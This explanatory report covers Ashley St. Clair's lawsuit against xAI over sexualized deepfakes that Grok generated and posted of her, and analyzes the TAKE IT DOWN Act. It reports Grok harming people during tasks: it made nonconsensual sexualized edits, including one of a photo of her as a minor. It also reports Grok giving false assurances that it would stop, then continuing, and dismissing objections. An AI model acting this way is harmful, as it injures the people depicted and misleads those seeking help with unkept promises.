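# Ashley St. Clair's Takedown Requests to xAI and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

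## Grok's image edits, St. Clair's lawsuit and the 2025 Act

Ashley St. Clair is an American writer and political commentator who sued the AI company xAI in January 2026. She alleges that the company's chatbot, Grok, made sexualized fake images of her and posted them on the social network X, and that many of them stayed online after she reported them. Eight months earlier, the United States had enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act ("the Act"), a law on intimate images published without consent. It requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This requirement took effect on 19 May 2026, after she had sued.

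Whether the Act would have helped St. Clair if its takedown obligation had been in effect depends on the Act's wording and on the unusual fact that Grok both generated the pictures and posted them.

### How an edit reached the public

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owns X. People can use Grok through its own app and website, but the chatbot also has a public account on X, and most of the January uproar concerned that account. A user who saw a photograph in someone's post could write a reply under it, tag the Grok account and type an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Grok generated an altered version of the photograph and posted it publicly from its own account. The person in the photograph had no part in any of this and might learn of it only on seeing the result.

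The European nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that asked Grok for images between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. According to its report *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), 95% of the mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts. Not every reply asked for an edit of the other person's photograph, so the figure somewhat overstates that practice, but it shows that people mostly used Grok on material someone else had posted. Plain requests worked, so users needed no tricks to get past a filter. AI Forensics also notes that Grok's images on X were public by default, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives the picture privately to the user, who then decides whether to share it.

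In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let users generate adult content on Grok's website. Requests for Grok's X account to undress people grew through December, then jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted the account's images using data from an analytics company that collects X posts. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many. The women in the altered pictures included well-known influencers, musicians and actresses, as well as others who appeared to be everyday users of X.

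### How many of the images were sexualized

Most accounts repeat a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that researches online abuse. It estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children.

To reach its estimate, CCDH drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok generated in the period, used an AI tool to sort them, and scaled up the result, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, or 65%, which scales to 3,002,712. Of the sexualized images in the sample, 101 probably showed children, which scales to 23,338.

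With a random sample that large, sampling error should shift the 65% by no more than a percentage point. Sampling error matters more for the second number, because a count of 101 can easily be off by a fifth in either direction. The sample is therefore consistent with anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

The bigger uncertainties come from what CCDH counted. Its definition included photorealistic images of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids, so an ordinary bikini picture would count. The researchers also did not look at the prompts, so they could not separate edits of a real person's photograph from pictures of people who do not exist, or edits made without permission from those people requested of themselves. Engadget also advised some caution about the AI sorting, though in South West Londoner's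 *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed". The 3 million figure looks like a fair estimate of how many sexualized images Grok produced, on a broad definition, but it can only be an upper limit on how many images people made of real women against their will.

Two other counts used different methods. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to pick out women in 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualized images of women, which comes to at least 1.8 million over nine days. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of a separate set of 20,000 images from the last week of December. The teams measured somewhat different things,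 but with results between 41% and 65%, the scale is hard to dispute. None of them tried to measure how many of the images would fall under the Act, which uses a narrower definition than "sexualized".

On 14 January, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", according to Delouya's *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*. Neither his reply nor CCDH's figure of 23,000 refutes the other, because CCDH's category includes children in swimwear.

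CCDH also found that 29% of the images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even when a post was gone, the image remained available to anyone with its direct web address, which is a difficulty for any law that relies on removal.

### What X restricted, and what still worked

X first limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). The idea was that people who had given their card details would be easier to trace. Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that this was unconvincing because people can easily supply false information and temporary payment methods.

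The broader restrictions came on 14 January. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes the statement from X's safety team, which contained two measures. The first blocked all users, paying or not, from using the Grok account to edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". In the second, X promised to block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing through either the Grok account or the Grok chat inside X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Press reports sometimes conflated the two measures. The Associated Press, for instance, described the editing ban as applying only where such edits are illegal, which is narrower than X's wording.

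AI Forensics found that the share of the public account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The announcement of the 14th can hardly explain a drop that early, so the paywall, or some filter that X had not announced, must have caused part of it. After the announcement, according to Conger and colleagues, requests to put women in bikinis mostly got no result from the account, though it still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

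Away from the public account, much less had changed. The best evidence is a test by nine Reuters reporters, published as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* carries the numbers:

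- In the first round, on 14 to 16 January, Grok produced a sexualized image for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of the 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had stated that the image would serve to degrade the person.
- In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance.

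Identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama produced no images, so blocking such requests was evidently feasible. However, the reporters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and it did not produce any. The test therefore shows how weak Grok's restrictions were, but not that Grok was still making images of the kind the Act covers.

Other testers found similar gaps. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter at The Verge got Grok to remove the clothing from photographs of himself on the app, on the website and in X's chat interface. AI Forensics reported that people could still generate sexualized images of individuals on 20 January. It also analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed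 nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of political figures.

So X had largely stopped Grok from publishing the pictures itself, but had left the private image tools available. Anyone could still generate an image in the app and post it on X. Two weeks after the restrictions, St. Clair said in an interview for *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex* (Nolan, 2026) that users had turned to the stand-alone app and that images of her were still circulating on X.

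### The lawsuit

St. Clair was 27 when she sued. She had made her name as a conservative influencer, had about a million followers on X, and is the mother of one of Musk's children. Her law firm, C.A. Goldberg, filed the case in a New York state court on 15 January 2026, the day after X announced its restrictions. (Delouya's report for CNN puts the filing a day earlier, but the firm's own date agrees with the other press accounts.)

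In her complaint, St. Clair alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her at users' request and distributed the results on X, and that it continued after she publicly told it she did not consent. She also alleges that she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed and that xAI failed to remove them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). When The Associated Press asked xAI about the allegations, the company replied only, "Legacy Media Lies".

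xAI moved fast in court. On the day of the filing its lawyers transferred the case to the federal court in Manhattan, where the docket lists it as Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026). The same day the company sued St. Clair in a federal court in Texas, on the ground that the user agreement she had accepted requires people to bring any suit against it there. St. Clair's answer is that those terms do not apply, because she is suing over images that others had Grok make of her and not over her own use of the service. She later asked the Texas court to throw xAI's suit out, and xAI asked it to let the suit proceed, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports.

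### The Act and Section 230

The Act was already law during these events. The Senate passed it on 13 February 2025 and the House of Representatives on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025 as Public Law 119-12. Its short title is an acronym for "Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks". U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has two operative parts, which bind different people and took effect a year apart.

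Section 2 is a criminal ban, in force since the day of signature. It makes it a crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" certain images of an identifiable person. The statute's general term for them is an intimate visual depiction, which it borrows from an earlier federal law and which depends on what the image shows. An intimate visual depiction that someone has made or altered with technology, and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one, is a digital forgery. For a digital forgery of an adult, prosecutors have to prove all of the following beyond a reasonable doubt, in addition to knowing publication:

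- the person did not consent to the publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what the image shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause it, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three for images of minors. In cases involving minors, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire. Threatening to publish is also a crime. Section 2 does not criminalize making a digital forgery and keeping it to oneself, and it sets no deadline for websites to remove images.

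Section 3 of the Act sets the deadline for covered platforms, which are mainly public websites and apps whose primary function is to give users a forum for their own content. Each platform must have a process for people to request in writing the removal of an intimate visual depiction of them that was published without their consent. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the depiction and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

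Congress gave platforms a year to set up the removal process, and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives the deadline as 19 May 2026. When St. Clair filed her suit, the criminal ban had been in force for almost eight months, but the removal duty would not take effect for another four.

Before the Act, American law mostly let platforms decide whether to remove what their users posted, mainly because Section 230, a 1996 provision, protects online services from most civil liability for content that other people supply. Someone harmed by a user's post can generally sue the user but not the site that hosts it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not specify how its removal duty fits with Section 230. Grok raises a further difficulty, since a picture that xAI's own software generates and posts may not count as content from somebody else.

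## What St. Clair reported and how X and Grok responded

St. Clair replied publicly to the Grok account to object to the images, and she also reported them to X. Grok's account promised to stop, and X emailed her that it had found no violation. Most of the evidence for this comes from St. Clair's own complaint of 15 January, her interviews that month, and her public posts on X. C.A. Goldberg published an amended complaint on 23 January, but news outlets quoted the original. Law360's coverage of the two lawsuits, up to August 2026, reports arguments over which court should hear the dispute, but no finding on whether her account is true.

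### The date of the first image

St. Clair alleged in her complaint that she discovered the first altered picture on or about 4 January 2025, according to The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI*. The year should almost certainly be 2026. Hunter's *X users tell Grok to undress women and girls in photos*, a Washington Post report from the first days of January 2026, reports that a friend texted St. Clair about the images on Sunday night, and 4 January fell on a Sunday in 2026 but on a Saturday in 2025. X did not introduce the "edit image" feature until late December 2025, according to Martin's *Elon Musk’s purported ex, Ashley St Clair, accuses Grok*, and Delouya's CNN report on the filing places the alleged events in "this month".

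The Associated Press reported that the images began appearing "last year". This probably repeats the dating error, since anyone who read the date 4 January 2025 in mid-January 2026 would naturally write "last year". If the report rested on separate evidence, there would be a real conflict.

The wrong year makes it seem that X ignored St. Clair for twelve months, when only eleven days passed between the first picture and the lawsuit. The Act also did not exist in January 2025, so even its criminal ban could not have applied then.

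### Her replies to Grok

The first picture St. Clair found showed her with two friends. A verified user had asked Grok to put all three women in bikinis, and Grok had posted the result. According to the complaint, St. Clair replied publicly that she did not consent to Grok undressing her, producing intimate content of her or altering her image in any way. Grok's account answered that in future her images would "not be used or altered without explicit consent", according to TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*.

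In an interview with NBC News, she described a less accommodating reply. According to The American Bazaar's account of the interview, she told Grok that she did not consent to the first post and asked for its removal, and Grok replied that the post was "humorous". The two versions could both be true, because she and the Grok account exchanged many messages that weekend.

Her posts from the time support the complaint's order of events, in which Grok made its first promise and then posted an edited version of a photograph taken when she was 14. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Baby Mama Threatens Legal Action Over His Pervy AI Bot*, published before she sued, quotes the thread that followed. St. Clair wrote that Grok had already confirmed it would stop, and asked for the post's identification number for a legal filing. Grok's account replied with an apology and added, "I'll ensure no further such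 images are generated involving you". When she told it to remove the post, it kept apologizing and said someone was urgently looking into her case. The post was still online when The Daily Beast published.

Grok's account made at least two promises, the second because the first had already failed. St. Clair clearly wrote those posts with court in mind, but the exchange was public, so reporters could read both sides. Fortune, NBC News and The Daily Beast also each viewed examples of the images.

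Even xAI relies on St. Clair's replies to Grok. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* (Belanger, 2026) describes an affidavit from Barry Murphy, an employee of X's safety team. According to St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, Murphy argues that St. Clair accepted xAI's terms of service by asking Grok to remove the images. Because this argument depends on her having made the requests, it makes it difficult for xAI to deny them later, though xAI can still dispute what Grok promised and whether the images were unlawful.

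Goldberg responds that St. Clair had little choice, because asking Grok was the only way to get an image off X quickly. But in the exchange The Daily Beast followed, asking Grok had not gotten the image removed.

### Why Grok's promise did not stop the images

Grok's written replies come from a language model, which predicts suitable text from the message and any other context it has. When a person writes that she does not consent, such a model will readily produce an apology and an assurance. The assurance has no further effect unless engineers have connected the model to something that can carry it out, such as a list of people whose photographs it must refuse to edit or a tool that deletes posts. When a different user later tags Grok under another photograph, the model probably does not have the earlier assurance in its context.

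St. Clair's description fits this. On 5 January she told Nolan (2026, *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she’s considering legal action*) that Grok noted her refusal, then kept producing images, which "only got more explicit". In the complaint, her lawyers call the promise a lie. A lie requires someone who knows the statement is false, and there may have been no such person. More likely, nobody at xAI had made the promise and no system existed to keep it. That hardly excuses the company, which let an account under its own brand give assurances to people asking for help.

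Other posts from the same account show that its statements are weak evidence of the company's position. Martin quotes one in which Grok wrote that it "deeply" regretted an image of two young girls, and another in which it dismissed objections to an image with "It's just pixels" and suggested that anyone upset should log off.

The promise from Grok's account covered only new images, so every picture already on X would have stayed there even if the promise had been kept.

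After a user reports a post, X's staff or software compares it with the platform's rules. X then deletes the post, restricts or suspends the account, or leaves everything as it is. The staff or software acts for the company, so an email from X saying that a particular post breaks no rule is much stronger evidence of what the company knew and chose than anything Grok wrote. However, the email is less well documented than Grok's replies.

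### Her reports to X

According to the complaint, as quoted by The Independent, St. Clair "also reported various images to X" and received an email that there was "no violation found".

Hunter had published a fuller version more than a week before the lawsuit. When St. Clair flagged posts showing her in sexualized outfits and poses, X deleted some and told her that others did not violate its guidelines. "I'm going through the same avenues as everyone else," she told Hunter, which suggests she used X's ordinary reporting tool rather than a private contact at the company.

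Both versions appear to rest on St. Clair's word, but the earlier one, which is more favorable to X, seems more reliable. She gave it within a day or two of the events and had no obvious reason to credit X with deletions that never happened. The complaint does not contradict it, since her lawyers alleged that "much" of the content stayed up, so X may have removed the rest. X seems to have acted on some of her reports and rejected others.

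The Associated Press gives a different order of events, in which the platform first told her that the images broke no rules and then promised not to allow anyone to use or alter her images without consent, as though X had changed its mind. But The Independent, TheWrap and NBC News' *Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sues* all attribute the promise to Grok, and her own posts put the first promise before the edit of the childhood photograph, on the first weekend. The Associated Press probably merged the chatbot's replies with the company's. It remains unclear whether the email arrived before or after the first promise.

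We can only guess why X would have found no violation. In its 14 January announcement, the company said it had zero tolerance for "nonconsensual nudity" and would remove such content immediately. A reviewer who read "nudity" literally could have allowed a picture of a woman in a bikini. The Act's definition raises a similar problem.

St. Clair also notified xAI that users were creating deepfakes of her as a child and as an adult, and asked it to prevent Grok from making them, according to NBC News. Her attorneys told The Independent that before filing, they notified the company, as New York law requires, that she would seek a temporary restraining order, so it had heard about the images from them by mid-January. Bloomberg Law mentions private removal requests, which could be her reports to X, her notice to xAI or both.

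The press accounts do not link any single report to a specific post, a time and a response from X. Those details would determine whether a report was a valid removal request under the Act and when the 48-hour removal period began.

### How long the images stayed online

The complaint's central allegation about delay is that much of the content remained publicly available on Grok's account "for over seven days", as quoted in The Independent. Engadget's *The mother of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI* paraphrases this as "up to seven days" after she reported the images. "Over" is the safer reading of what she alleges because it comes directly from the filing.

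Even the direct quotation doesn't make clear whether the seven days began when Grok posted each image or when St. Clair reported it. Only the time since her reports would measure X's response to her. If she meant that, the delay was more than three times what the Act now allows for a valid request.

NBC News checked independently on the evening of Monday 5 January, about a day after St. Clair first objected. According to The American Bazaar's account of its findings, many of the images were still online, but X had taken some down and suspended some of the accounts that had requested them. Because the check came so early, the images still online are weak evidence of a week's delay. The check does show that X did not ignore the matter completely. It also supports Hunter's report that X deleted some of what she flagged, although it does not show that her reports were the reason.

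Suspending the users who requested the pictures would have limited effect, because the pictures were on Grok's account, not theirs. Belanger adds that as of 22 January X had not confirmed whether it had banned anyone over the images.

Meanwhile, Grok continued to make new images of her. In the complaint, St. Clair calls the images that followed the promise "countless" but gives no figure. She told Nolan that by late January they included images of her being burned. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women*, which relays a WIRED investigation, reports that a video shared on X months later showed her dancing in a bikini and was made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Each new image would have needed its own report, so she would have had to keep filing reports even if X had handled every one promptly.

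### The alleged retaliation

St. Clair also alleges that X punished her for objecting. According to the press reports of her filing, X took these steps against her account:

- It put content warnings, for nudity and sexual content among other things, on her replies to Grok while it left the images up.
- It "deboosted" her, which means that it showed her posts to fewer people.
- It cancelled her Premium subscription, although she had paid for a year in August, and removed her verification checkmark.
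- It stopped her from earning money through the account.
- It barred her from buying Premium again.

St. Clair seems to have lost her verified status and her share of advertising revenue. Nolan reports both as fact, and anyone who opens the profile can see that a checkmark is missing. X's motive is much harder to establish. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Baby Mama Sues Over His Chatbot’s Creepy Deepfakes of Her* reports an explanation, "potential terms violations", but it came from the AI bot, and a chatbot's statement about why X acted deserves no more trust than its promises. The timing looks bad for X, but it is not enough to distinguish a reprisal from rule enforcement that happened to fall in the same fortnight, and the reports do not date each step.

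If St. Clair's replies displayed the pictures or appeared directly under them, an automated filter could plausibly have added the content warnings without anyone deciding to silence her. X's software would then have treated as sexual some of the same material in which X had found no violation. Both could happen because a platform can permit adult content and still put a warning on it. St. Clair was understandably upset that the warning appeared on her objection.

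Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* quotes the allegation by St. Clair's lawyers that the defendants retaliated by "demonetizing her X account and generating multitudes more" images of her. The claim about the images is weaker than the one about demonetization, because users prompted the images. St. Clair herself has said that the more she spoke out, the more people targeted her, and hostile users can explain that increase without any decision by xAI. To show retaliation, she would need evidence that the company wanted those images made. Her allegation that xAI knew what users were doing and failed to stop them does not depend on that motive.

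### What X and xAI told the press

X's public statements at the time were general. On Saturday 3 January, the day before St. Clair found the first picture, its safety account posted that X acts against illegal content by removing it, permanently suspending accounts and working with law enforcement. Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". When NBC News asked about St. Clair's allegations, X repeated Musk's sentence, which places responsibility on the users who write the prompts and does not address what X does when the person in a picture reports it.

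xAI's "Legacy Media Lies", its answer to the Associated Press about the lawsuit, was not written for her case. The company had already sent the same three words to Reuters in response to reports about sexualized images of children, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women*. Hunter and Delouya received no comment, and Musk's representatives did not answer Nolan's specific questions. A stock reply like this rejects the coverage as a whole, but it neither confirms nor denies that X received St. Clair's reports, sent her the email or cancelled her subscription because she had objected.

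## Who must remove an image: the host, the poster and the AI developer

St. Clair reported the pictures to Grok's account, which had posted them, and to X, which displayed them. Section 3 of the Act requires the site to remove an image, but places no such duty on the person who posted it or the company whose AI made it. In January 2026 a single corporate group ran X, the Grok account and the AI behind it, so this division makes little practical difference for pictures on X. It matters much more for pictures that stay inside the Grok app, and for the Act's criminal ban, which applies to whoever publishes an image.

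### Which services the Act covers

The U.S. Congress defined a covered platform as a website, online service, online application or mobile application that serves the public and meets either of these tests:

- It "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", such as messages, videos, images, games or audio files.
- It publishes, curates, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate visual depictions "in the regular course of trade or business".

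Social networks are the obvious example of a forum. The FTC's guidance for businesses also lists messaging, image-sharing, video-sharing and gaming platforms. The definition sets no minimum size, and nonprofit sites have to comply too.

The trade-or-business test applies to sites that deal in such images, whoever supplies them. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) quotes Omny Miranda Martone, head of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, who thinks the FTC would act if there were large numbers of posts on a site like MrDeepFakes, a now-defunct hub for fake celebrity pornography. A site whose owner chose every video would still be a covered platform if nonconsensual images were a regular part of its business, even though it would not be a forum for users.

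Congress excluded broadband internet providers and email. It also excluded services that consist primarily of material the provider has preselected, if any chat or comment function is incidental to, directly related to, or dependent on that material. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, law professor Miers (2025) reads this as protection for online retailers, streaming services such as Netflix, and news sites with comment sections. A site that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images can't use this exclusion.

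### X and the Grok account

X is a covered platform on any sensible reading, because it is open to the public and its main purpose is to carry its users' posts. In May 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including X, about their obligations under Section 3, according to Gizmodo's *FTC's Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* (2026). The letter is not a court ruling, but X would have very little basis for disputing that it is covered.

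The Grok account is an account on X, not a separate platform, and xAI's software writes its posts. The Act does not define "user-generated", which leaves open whether the term covers a picture Grok makes at a user's prompt. The user contributes by choosing the photograph and the instruction, but Grok produces the picture and posts it under its own name. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says in CyberScoop's *‘Elon Musk is playing with fire’* that there is "a good argument" that Grok at least played a role in creating the image. St. Clair's lawyers go further in the complaint, as quoted by The Verge: "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation."

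X's duty to remove an image doesn't depend on who is right. Whether content is user-generated affects only whether a service is a covered platform, and a service qualifies if it is *primarily* a forum for such content. Even in early January, Grok's millions of images were few compared with everything that people post on X. Section 3 applies to any intimate visual depiction "published on the covered platform" without the consent of the person shown, and it doesn't require that a user published it. X would therefore have to remove a qualifying picture from the Grok account just as it would one from a stranger's account. It is hard to see a good argument for reading the Act to cover images posted by X's users but not those posted by its own chatbot.

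The authorship question is much more important to St. Clair's lawsuit, since Section 230 protects a service only for content that someone else supplied.

### The Grok app and website

The stand-alone Grok service is a harder case. It serves the public, but it is not obviously a forum, because that word suggests a place where people see one another's material, and the app ordinarily shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. Even if everything a user prompts counts as user-generated, a private exchange with a chatbot is an unusual kind of forum. The Grok chat inside X raises a similar problem. It is part of a covered platform, but a picture made there is not "published" in any ordinary sense until somebody posts it.

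According to Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*, a law firm's guide for AI companies, text-only AI products may fall under the Act if they include features such as user galleries, where people upload, store or share images. By the same logic, a public gallery of images people made with Grok would resemble a forum much more than a private chat history does.

The FTC might have a stronger case under the trade-or-business test, because a service can "make available" an image without running a forum. Most of the content AI Forensics found in users' conversations with Grok was sexual, but some of it may have shown invented people or people who had consented. The FTC would have to show that nonconsensual pictures of real people, explicit enough to meet the statutory definition, were a regular part of the business rather than an occasional misuse of it, and none of the published tests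 of Grok measured that.

Miers thinks the Act probably covers generative AI tools, and that a system which generates and displays an intimate image at a user's direction could be subject to the removal duty. But Miers also says the Act leaves unclear how the duty would work for a service that does not host images in the usual way. The provider could delete a stored picture. In theory it could also retrain its model, but Section 3 requires the removal of a particular depiction, and it would be a stretch to read that as requiring changes to what a model can generate. The FTC's examples of covered platforms do not include image generators, although the agency does not present its list as complete.

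xAI would face an awkward choice in arguing about this. If it says that Grok's pictures are really its users' content, it improves its position under Section 230 but makes the app look more like a forum for user-generated content. If it says that the pictures are its own, the forum test becomes easier to escape, and Section 230 becomes harder to invoke.

Even if the Grok app is a covered platform, the duty to remove an image begins only when the person shown in it asks, and people cannot report a picture they don't know exists. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a plaintiff who alleges that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor. According to xAI's court motion, she learned in February 2026 of his arrest on charges related to child sexual abuse material. Nobody had shared the images on X, so X had nothing to take down, and a removal form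 in the Grok app would have been little use to her before the arrest.

### Making images and hosting them

Section 3 does not prohibit a company from generating intimate images. A company could promptly remove every image a person validly reported while its AI kept producing new ones of her.

Critics of xAI have concentrated on its role in generating the images. In a 5 January letter to regulators, *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, Winters (2026) accused xAI of "creating and distributing" nonconsensual images. Winters, who directs AI policy at the Consumer Federation of America, added that the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company" and not from a chatbot acting on its own. An essay in Just Security makes the related argument that easy access to unlawful outputs is a problem in itself, and that lawmakers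 should address the capability as well as the content. Section 3 addresses only the content. Had it been in force in January, it could have required X to delete pictures of St. Clair, but not to stop Grok from generating them.

Minnesota instead has a law against "nudification" technology, which xAI has sued to block. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, defends the suit despite a low opinion of Musk and Grok, arguing that the law is so overbroad that it is "pretty clearly unconstitutional". Even if the Minnesota law is constitutional, a ban on a tool is harder to draft than a removal rule. The same software can make lawful and unlawful pictures, so legislators have to describe in advance what it must refuse to do, whereas a removal rule applies to a specific picture that already exists.

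### Which company ran what

The company names in the lawsuits are easy to confuse. X Corp. operates the social network. Plaintiffs usually name X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC as the developers of Grok. xAI and X merged in March 2025, and X.AI Holdings Corp. was the group's parent in January 2026.

Musk folded xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, KQED reports. SpaceX therefore ultimately owned both the social network and the chatbot by 19 May, when the removal duty began. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over Grok's images in November, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026).

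St. Clair sued the parent company. Law360's docket page lists the case as *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp.*, and press reports of the filing say she sued xAI, not X. Captions are often incomplete, so there may be other defendants. The companies' suit against her in Texas, which Law360 lists as *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), has more than one plaintiff, with X.AI LLC named first.

Plaintiffs in similar cases have chosen different defendants. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 23 January by a woman suing as Jane Doe on behalf of a class, names X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC, although it concerns images "publicly posted on X". Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued X Corp. as well as the AI companies on 18 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). The early focus on the developer was probably deliberate, because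 a plaintiff who blames the maker of a defective product has a better chance of avoiding Section 230 than one who blames the site that displayed the image.

St. Clair's choice of defendant would not matter under Section 3, because a person sends a removal request to the platform and does not need to know which company owns it. The corporate structure matters more when someone has to prove what a company knew. American law ordinarily treats a parent and its subsidiaries as separate, so the company that runs the Grok account is not automatically treated as knowing what an X Corp. employee learned from a user's report.

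### Could a company "knowingly publish" Grok's pictures?

Section 2's criminal ban applies to "any person", and federal statutes normally use "person" to include companies.

Congress defined neither "knowingly" nor "publish". The Congressional Research Service expects that courts would start from the ordinary meaning of "publish", which is to make something generally known or to distribute it to the public. A post from Grok's public account clearly qualifies, but a picture the app gives to one user probably doesn't. However, a federal court once treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing under a different section of the same statute. If a judge found "publish" ambiguous, the rule of lenity would support the narrower meaning, because under that rule courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

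Several lawyers and reporters have assumed that only users risk criminal charges. CyberScoop reported in January that the penalties would let the Justice Department charge the individuals who prompted Grok, "not the company or Musk himself". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025), a note to the law firm's clients, had said more tentatively that criminal liability "appears to be aimed at end users" who post images. This view fits an ordinary social network, where the user makes the post, better than it fits Grok, where the user only asks for the image and xAI's account posts it. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* made this point within weeks of the Act's signing, when discussing a woman whose selfie a user had asked Grok to edit: "this is something Grok posted, and Grok is operated by X".

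The users could still be prosecuted. Anyone who tagged Grok under a photograph knew that the reply would be public, and federal law punishes a person who willfully causes someone else to commit a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves. A prosecutor could also make the simpler argument that the user published the image through Grok.

xAI's best defense is that it did not knowingly publish the images. In criminal law, "knowingly" usually means that the defendant was aware of the facts that make the conduct a crime, even if unaware of the law. xAI would have had to know that it was publishing an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person. But Grok posts automatically, and presumably no employee looked at most of the pictures before they appeared. By the first days of January, the company surely knew in general what users were asking for. Miers notes that the Supreme Court's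 *Taamneh* decision gives services some protection because it distinguishes general awareness of harmful conduct from the specific knowledge needed for aiding and abetting. Prosecutors might reply that courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. They would then need evidence that people at xAI believed Grok was posting images explicit enough to fall under the Act, which the bikini pictures were not.

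Miers argues that once a service has received a request about a particular image, it arguably has actual knowledge of that image. If X reviewed pictures of St. Clair and emailed her that it had found no violation, it would struggle to deny knowing about them. Al-Khatahtbeh's allegation is worse for X. She says that after she reported images of herself on or around 2 January, they "were just hidden from Plaintiff's view" while everyone else could still see them. If that is true, a person or automated system at X had identified the exact posts.

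But by then the images were already online, so prosecutors would have to argue that leaving a post up counts as publishing it. X's servers do keep delivering the picture to every new visitor, and X could stop them at any time, but most people would say that a post is published once, when it goes up. Congress also dealt separately with platforms that ignore requests and made the penalty civil, so it would be odd if the same inaction were already a crime under Section 2. Miers considers the point unsettled, and a cautious court would probably side with the defendant.

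A stronger case might involve a new picture. Suppose people at xAI knew that the bot kept producing explicit images of a named woman who had objected, and they left it running although they could have blocked the images. The bot's next post would be a new publication, and the company would know nearly everything except what that one picture looked like. If the image showed her as an adult, proof that it harmed her would be enough, whatever the company intended. If it showed her as a minor, the Act would require specific intent, which would be difficult to prove for a company whose software acted on a stranger's request.

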